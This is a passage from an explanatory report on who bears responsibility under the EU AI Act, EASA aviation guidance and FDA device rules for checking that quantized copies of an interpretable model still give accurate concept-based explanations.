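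The main high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the rules' new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on enforcement and remedies, so anyone relying on it before then would need to check when it starts to apply.

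A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that alters a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties under the article reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*. One trigger is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose.

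Those requirements include transparency. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system that relies on a concept layer to meet Article 13, then replaces the model with a 4-bit copy to save money. If the layer's concept names are no longer accurate, the bank may have made a substantial modification, even though the scores are as accurate as before. If the original provider had planned for and assessed the 4-bit version, the switch would probably not count as one. It is unclear how much damage counts as affecting compliance, and the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on the question when CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) appeared in June.

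Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their providers must document them for companies that build on them, though the Act exempts many free and open-source models from this duty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as training the original did.

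Quantization takes far less computation than that. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so Steerling's 8.4 billion weights and 1.35 trillion tokens come to about 7 × 10²² operations. Crossing the threshold would take fine-tuning on about 450 billion tokens. Quantizing the model with a million tokens of calibration text takes less than a millionth of that computation. Because the threshold measures only computation, a converter could destroy every explanation and remain far below it. Steerling may not even count as a general-purpose model. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the law firm CMS, the rules presume that a model is general-purpose starting at 10²³ operations.

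Conversion alone therefore probably doesn't make someone the provider of a new general-purpose model, as *safmn sr GGUF* says. This leaves a gap, because the original developer has documented a different set of weights, the converter has no duties under these rules, and the high-risk rules apply only once somebody puts the copy to a high-risk use.

### Aviation and medical devices

Aviation regulators already treat the converted model as something to check separately. *CoDANN II* (2021), a report by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, describes two rounds of verification during development. Developers verify the learning process after training. They then implement the model in the form that will run on the aircraft, called the inference model, and verify that too.

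Whether this second round has to cover explanations is less clear. EASA's machine-learning guidance has one section on verifying the inference model and a separate chapter on explainability. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA describes assurance in terms of performance, as evidence that a system "performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". EASA lists explainability, which concerns the information people need to understand a system's function, as a separate theme but recommends considering the themes together. Verification should logically include the explanation if the system's intended function includes explaining a warning to a pilot, but the quoted wording does not require a new test of the explanation after conversion if it is an extra.

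EASA is turning its guidance into formal rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the first proposal follows the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and that EASA planned a second one for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a US medical device manufacturer generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety and effectiveness. The manufacturer can get some changes approved in advance, and avoid repeated submissions, by including a plan for them in its first submission. The current version of the guidance on these plans is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

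According to the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA recommends that a plan include the changes, "the associated methodology to develop, validate, and implement those modifications", and an assessment of their impact. A manufacturer that expects to move its x-ray model to a cheaper device could list 8-bit quantization in the plan and state how it will test the copy. Neither this wording nor the test of safety and effectiveness mentions explanations. They would become relevant if doctors depend on them. For example, if a radiologist uses the concept display to catch errors, a faulty display could make the device less safe.

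### Who should have the duty?

The developer knows most about what the explanations are supposed to do. Guide Labs has the concept labels and the training program, and it can measure the original model's results once for everyone. It could publish a kit like Moonshot's, with fixed passages and the original's concept activations on them. But it can't test copies it doesn't know about, and, as Wang and Buyya found, even copies with the same label usually differ. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the AI Act doesn't require people who modify a general-purpose model to tell its provider anything. Orrick suggests that providers require disclosure by contract, but such a contract is hard to enforce against anonymous volunteers who download a free model.

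The person who converts a model has both versions at hand, and a single test would serve everyone who downloads the file. Patodiya's screening shows that a basic check can take seconds. But many converters are volunteers who publish dozens of models and have no labels for any of them. They also don't know whether a file will be used in a chatbot or a clinic, so they can't choose the concepts that matter most. A strict duty to test might lead them to stop publishing, or to remove the concept heads and mark the file "text-only".

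Deployers know which concepts matter because they know what decisions the model will influence. They also owe an explanation under Article 86, so they have the strongest reason to find out whether it is true. But a deployer that uses an API may receive only text, and a small one may not have the hardware to run the original model for comparison. If the duty to check falls on deployers alone, hundreds of them may repeat the same test on the same file, or skip it.

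One way to divide the work is to require anyone who advertises explanations for a variant to publish test results from that variant, and anyone who hasn't tested them to say so on the model card. The developer's kit would make the test practical for converters, and deployers would add the few concepts their own decisions depend on. For downloaded files, a published checksum (a short code calculated from the file's contents) would let a deployer confirm that it has the tested file. An API customer would need the host to supply comparable evidence, such as the compressed concept activations described above.
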